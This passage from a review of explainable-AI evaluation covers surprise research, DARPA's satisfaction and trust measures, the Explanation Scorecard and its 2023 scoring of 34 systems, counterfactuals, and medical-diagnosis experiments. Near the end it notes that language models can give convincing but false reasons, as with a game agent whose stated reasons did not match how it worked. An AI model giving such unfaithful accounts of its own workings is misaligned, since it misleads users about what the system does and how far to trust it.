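| Unfamiliar kind of ending (turquoise skin) | 5.73 | 6.21 |
| After explaining the ending | 4.40 | 5.09 |
| After answering simple questions | 5.27 | 5.56 |

Probability could also explain the large difference between endings, because turquoise skin is much less likely than red skin. Foster and Keane accept that theories based on probability make the same prediction here. Writing an explanation had a smaller but more telling effect. It lowered surprise in both experiments, though it doesn't obviously change how likely the event was. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane later reported eight experiments with varied materials and measures, and concluded that difficulty of explanation was the best predictor of surprise.

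This supports the plausibility transition model's link between strain and events that are hard to explain, which is why Klein and colleagues draw on the work. They concede that the effort of retrieving and combining information might account for the strain by itself, but they think there is also a feeling that the pieces have clicked into place. They predict that when this happens, people will abruptly stop trying to close a gap instead of tapering off. Foster and Keane's ratings can't test that prediction, because each participant rated an ending only once.

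The two accounts differ over the order of events. In the team's model, surprise comes first and explaining follows. For Foster and Keane, surprise directs attention to a discrepancy, but the strength of the surprise is a side effect of trying to explain that discrepancy, so explaining has already begun by the time people know how surprised they are. Their experiments don't test whether surprise makes people start explaining without being asked, since the researchers told one group to explain and gave the other a different task.

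Research on inconsistency comes closer to testing that. *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of studies by Philip Johnson-Laird, Sangeet Khemlani and others, reports that people spontaneously produce explanations when they detect an inconsistency. For example, someone might believe that a causeway is always dry at low tide, then find it under water at low tide. In the studies, people often explained such conflicts with a new cause, such as a burst pipe, and used it to weaken or reject the general rule. William James thought people change their beliefs as little as possible, which here might mean noting only one exception to the rule. The results support the team's claim about what triggers explanation, and they fit the Data/Frame model, in which people can replace a frame as well as patch it.

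The same research raises a difficulty for the model's claim that people abandon a bad story when too many anomalies have built up. In the studies, people who had an explanation available were less likely to judge inconsistent statements as inconsistent, whether or not the explanation was true. As *Explanatory reasoning* puts it, "to explain an inconsistency is often to explain it away." If each anomaly stops looking like one once it is explained, too few may build up to make someone give up the story. The lost driver who has decided that the river is a tributary may no longer count the river as evidence against her story when the next road sign is wrong too.

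## How the team's ideas are used to judge AI explanations

The psychology team in DARPA's program developed measures for three ways of judging an AI system's explanation. Suppose a bank's system advises a loan officer to refuse a florist's application and gives a reason. An evaluator could inspect the wording of the reason, ask the officer whether it satisfied her, or check what she now expects the system to do with the next application. The results don't always agree.

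### The evaluation chain and its measures

The team drew a simple diagram for the program's tests that presents explaining as a chain from the system's explanation, to the user's understanding, to better performance. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, describes what to measure along this chain.

*Goodness* concerns the explanation alone. Judges who did not build the system answer yes or no to seven items, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough. *Satisfaction* is the user's rating of the explanation, on a five-point scale, after working with the system. The two sets of items are almost identical, so the main difference is who answers them and when. According to XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, the checklist still needs reliability data, which would show whether judges answer consistently.

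The user's mental model takes more work to measure. *Measures for explainable AI* lists 11 methods, from thinking aloud to drawing diagrams. In a prediction task, the loan officer would also say how confident she is and explain her answers. She could instead look for errors that researchers have planted in a description of the system.

Performance means the results that the officer and the system achieve together. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the program's first tests: the system with explanations, the system without them, the system with only some of them, and a conventional system that can't produce explanations. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparison with the conventional system shows whether making the new system explainable lowered performance.

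Trust scores are the easiest of these measures to misread. The team's trust scale, reprinted in *Features of Explainability* (2022), includes the item "I can count on it to be correct all the time." An officer who knows that the system misjudges seasonal businesses should disagree with that statement. A high score therefore means only that the user trusts the system more, and researchers have to compare it with the system's actual reliability to find out whether that trust is appropriate.

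### Satisfaction without understanding

The satisfaction scale asks users whether they know how the system works, so the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate their own understanding, can inflate their answers. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that asking people to put their understanding into words can correct the overestimate. Even then, people may defend a simplistic idea with arguments that the psychologist Paul Feltovich and colleagues called "knowledge shields".

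Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested how far people's satisfaction with an explanation can differ from how much they learn from it. They had 189 people practice choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group saw nothing else, another also got an explanation that added no information, and a third got a useful explanation. All three groups then worked through ten more cases without help.

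People who received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who received empty ones, but not significantly smaller errors than those who received none. They earned larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Yet people rated the empty and useful explanations as equally satisfying, though with 63 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. A bank that relied on the ratings would have had no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

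*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found no significant difference in satisfaction between empty and useful explanations. However, it did not show that empty explanations were more satisfying than none, so its ratings may have been too insensitive to detect a difference. Shymanski and colleagues cite more direct evidence of the illusion from Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood a system after seeing inadequate local explanations. The participants lowered their ratings after a test of their mental models.

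### From "spoon feeding" to the Explanation Scorecard

The team's complaint about "spoon feeding" also applied to its own chain. Between receiving an explanation and understanding it, the officer may compare the florist with earlier applicants, guess at a rule and look for exceptions. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues connect this effort with memory research from the 1970s, which showed that people remember material better when they process its meaning instead of its surface features. They also cite decades of research on tutoring programs, which found that an effective tutor had to help learners compare cases and fit scattered facts into more general ideas.

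This led to the Explanation Scorecard, a seven-level scale for rating how much an AI system's explanations support the user's sensemaking. Klein and Mueller created the first version during the DARPA program, based on the team's work on self-explaining. The Scorecard deliberately does not classify explanations as local or global, so a chart of feature weights is at Level 1 whether it covers one refusal or every decision the system makes.

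Here is how the levels might look in the bank's system. A system with no explanatory material scores "null".

| Level | What it provides | What the loan officer gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | A chart showing that recent income and existing debts counted most |
| 2. Instances of success | Cases it got right | Borrowers it approved who repaid their loans |
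| 3. Instances of failure | Cases it got wrong | A ski shop it approved in March that later defaulted |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | A rule: approve if income over the last three months is at least four times the repayments for that period |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | A note that three months' income is misleading for seasonal businesses |
| 6. Exploration | A way to see what would change the decision | A form where she can alter the florist's income or the month and see the new result |
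| 7. Interactive adaptation | Feedback that improves the AI and its explanations while the user also learns | A way to tell the system to use a full year's income, after which it revises its model and shows her the effect |

Failures rank above successes because they can refute a wrong guess. If the officer believes that the system checks a full year's income, the borrowers who repaid may all fit that belief, but the ski shop, which had a good winter and a poor year, does not. Lending also shows a practical limit of Levels 2 and 3, since a bank learns whether the people it approved repay but rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

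A system's score is the highest level that any of its explanations reaches, even if it skips lower levels. The bank could therefore score 6 with the form alone, without showing the officer a failure.

The order of the levels has changed. In Mueller, Veinott and colleagues' version, diagnosis of failures was at the top, examples of failure ranked above the AI's reasoning, and general descriptions of mechanisms had their own level. By 2023 the mechanism level was gone and diagnosis had dropped below exploration. The team made its revisions after talking with developers and scoring published systems, so the new order doesn't reflect tests of which explanations helped users more. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues had said that a higher level would not necessarily work better in a given case, though they expected higher levels to provide more relevant information in general.

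### The 2023 study of 34 systems

In 2023, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues applied the Scorecard to published XAI systems. Their search found 165 articles, and they kept the 33 that reported on the development of a system and showed explanations that a machine had generated. One article described two systems, so they had 34 systems in all.

Two raters working independently agreed on about half the scores. That is low for a measuring instrument, though they would have agreed only about a quarter of the time if they had assigned levels at random in the proportions of the final results. Discussion raised agreement to 70%. A third rater then joined, and the team refined the definitions of Levels 4 to 7 and dropped its assumption that each level had to include the ones below it. After these changes, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 70% to 87%, and a final discussion brought it to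 100%.

That final figure shows that three colleagues could resolve their disagreements. New raters might agree less, because the team had adjusted the definitions to fit the systems it was scoring.

The published totals need correcting too. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues state that 11 reports reached Levels 6 and 7, but their individual entries give 14 systems from 13 reports:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
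| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

Their totals by type of application add up to 33, apparently because they count 15 classification systems although the entries include 16. These slips don't change the overall pattern, in which most systems either pointed to features or allowed some kind of exploration. No system was scored at Level 5, partly because of the scoring rule. One system for analyzing self-driving cars explained why the cars had failed, but it also let users change the inputs, so it was scored at Level 6.

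Level 6 covered systems of very different usefulness. One data-analysis tool reached it with a slider that let users choose how detailed the text should be. A surgical tool reached it with a "what-if" function, although the tool showed users little about how their changes affected the predicted outcome. The levels are also only ranked, with no fixed distance between them. Moving from 1 to 2 might help a user more than moving from 5 to 6, so an average score would mean little.

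Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues concluded that the field was making progress. Going by the dates in their article, 6 of the 12 systems from 2020 or later reached Level 6 or 7, compared with 8 of the 22 earlier ones. With so few systems, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Five of the eleven systems in the early phase of DARPA's XAI program offered only Level 1 explanations. Only 11 of the 165 reports in the original search discussed experiments with people. The 2023 study did not include such an experiment either. It left open whether higher levels give users better mental models, and proposed using the team's own measures to find out.

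### The dispute over counterfactuals

Most of the systems at Level 6 reached it by giving counterfactuals, which tell the user what would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) doubt that these are enough. In their example, a bank's system refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 but would have been approved at $35,000. The counterfactual doesn't show him whether every extra dollar helps or income makes no difference until it reaches $35,000. He also can't tell whether $34,000 would be enough if he enrolled in an MBA.

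White and d'Avila Garcez draw on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation to argue that a satisfactory explanation needs an equation as well as a counterfactual. The equation must be at least approximately true and relate the decision to the applicant's characteristics. It shows Mr Jones how the decision depends on his characteristics across a range of cases, not just the one a counterfactual describes.

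Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues reply that this objection assumes an explanation has served its purpose once the user has received and understood it. In their view, a counterfactual shows people that they can explore further and how to do so. This is especially useful near the boundary between two decisions, where a small change can alter the outcome.

The reply is convincing if Mr Jones can try other figures himself. He could enter $33,000 and then $34,000, and trace part of the curve without seeing an equation. The reply is less convincing if he only gets a letter with one counterfactual in it. The 2023 study gave Level 6 both to systems that let users try other figures and to systems that chose the counterfactuals for them, including White and d'Avila Garcez's own. The two sides are also closer than the exchange suggests. White and d'Avila Garcez object to counterfactuals presented alone,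 and they accept that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank customer, who may only want to know which factors mattered most.

Another DARPA team's experience gives some support to exploration. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* recounts that heat maps, sentences and lists of features had limited benefits when the team only displayed them with the system's answers, for example to teach people to identify birds. Many other teams got better results when users could interact with explanations. The team then let users edit an explanation and made the system change its behavior to match, which resembles Level 7. This is a retrospective account of different projects, so it can't separate the effect of interaction from the projects' other differences.

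### When explanations help

Lamia Alam and Mueller tested timing more directly in their experiments on medical diagnosis. In the first experiment in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients with stomach trouble. A simulated system called MediBot diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the symptoms. The patients did not improve, and after several simulated weeks MediBot changed its diagnosis to celiac disease.

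One group got no explanations, and another got a global explanation at the start, including an example in which a likely first diagnosis turned out to be wrong. A third group got local explanations every week, with a chart of how probable each disease was. The local explanations helped most around the change of diagnosis, when they typically prevented a sharp fall in satisfaction and trust. The global explanation did not raise these ratings, even though its example had shown that a first diagnosis could be wrong.

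At the end, the students rated four statements about their understanding of MediBot. Those given global or local explanations reported better understanding than those given none on two statements, including one about why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. The global and local groups did not differ significantly on any statement in pairwise comparisons, although Alam and Mueller write that global explanations did better. The experiment therefore supports giving some explanation, but it doesn't show that a global one produces better overall understanding than a local one.

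The second experiment, with 113 students, compared forms of local explanation. While MediBot was changing its diagnosis, students rated written reasons with charts or examples higher than no explanation on most measures, but they rated written reasons alone no higher. The groups hardly differed before or after that period, and everyone was satisfied once MediBot had found the right disease.

This fits the idea that surprise triggers the need for an explanation, and it gives developers a reason to withhold explanations when nothing has gone wrong. But the participants were students pretending to be ill, and every measure was a rating. No participant had to predict what MediBot would do with another patient.

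### The Stakeholder Playbook

The need for explanations also depends on a person's job. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and used the results to write a "Stakeholder Playbook" for developers. At the bank, a trainer would want a rich set of borderline applications, a procurement officer would ask whether the training data resembled the bank's own customers, and a lawyer would want to know the system's biases. Many interviewees preferred "poking around" in a system, or asking an engineer they trusted, to reading an explanation. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The Playbook covers nine groups, and most interviewees had held several roles, so the advice for any one group is based on very few people's answers.

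### Recent studies and language models

Researchers still use the team's satisfaction scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used it to study local and global explanations, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used it to evaluate explanations of a trained model. Both used eight items, one more than *Measures for explainable AI* lists. In the version that *Explaining AI Without Code* reproduces, the last item asks whether the explanations let users judge when to trust the model. That comes closer to measuring appropriate trust, but users are still rating their own judgment.

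Explanations written by language models do well on ratings of this kind. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared them with highlighted words, a typical Level 1 explanation, as a way of explaining how a system identifies fake reviews. Participants favored the language model's explanations on all six qualities they rated, especially satisfaction and understandability. Given the results of Shymanski and colleagues, those ratings alone can't show that people understood the system better.

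*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) complicates Alam and Mueller's finding that explanations help when something goes wrong. Explaining why an AI system had refused to answer made people more satisfied with the refusals when they were rare, but not when they were frequent.

The Scorecard also does not check whether an explanation is true of the system, a gap that matters more when a language model can produce a convincing reason for almost anything. In the 2023 study, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues gave Level 4, "AI reasoning", to a program that supplied reasons for a game-playing agent's moves, although they noted that the reasons did not describe how the agent worked. A loan officer could find such reasons clear, satisfying and easy to explore. Asking her to predict the system's next decisions would be a better test, because a false account of how it works should eventually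 lead her to wrong predictions.
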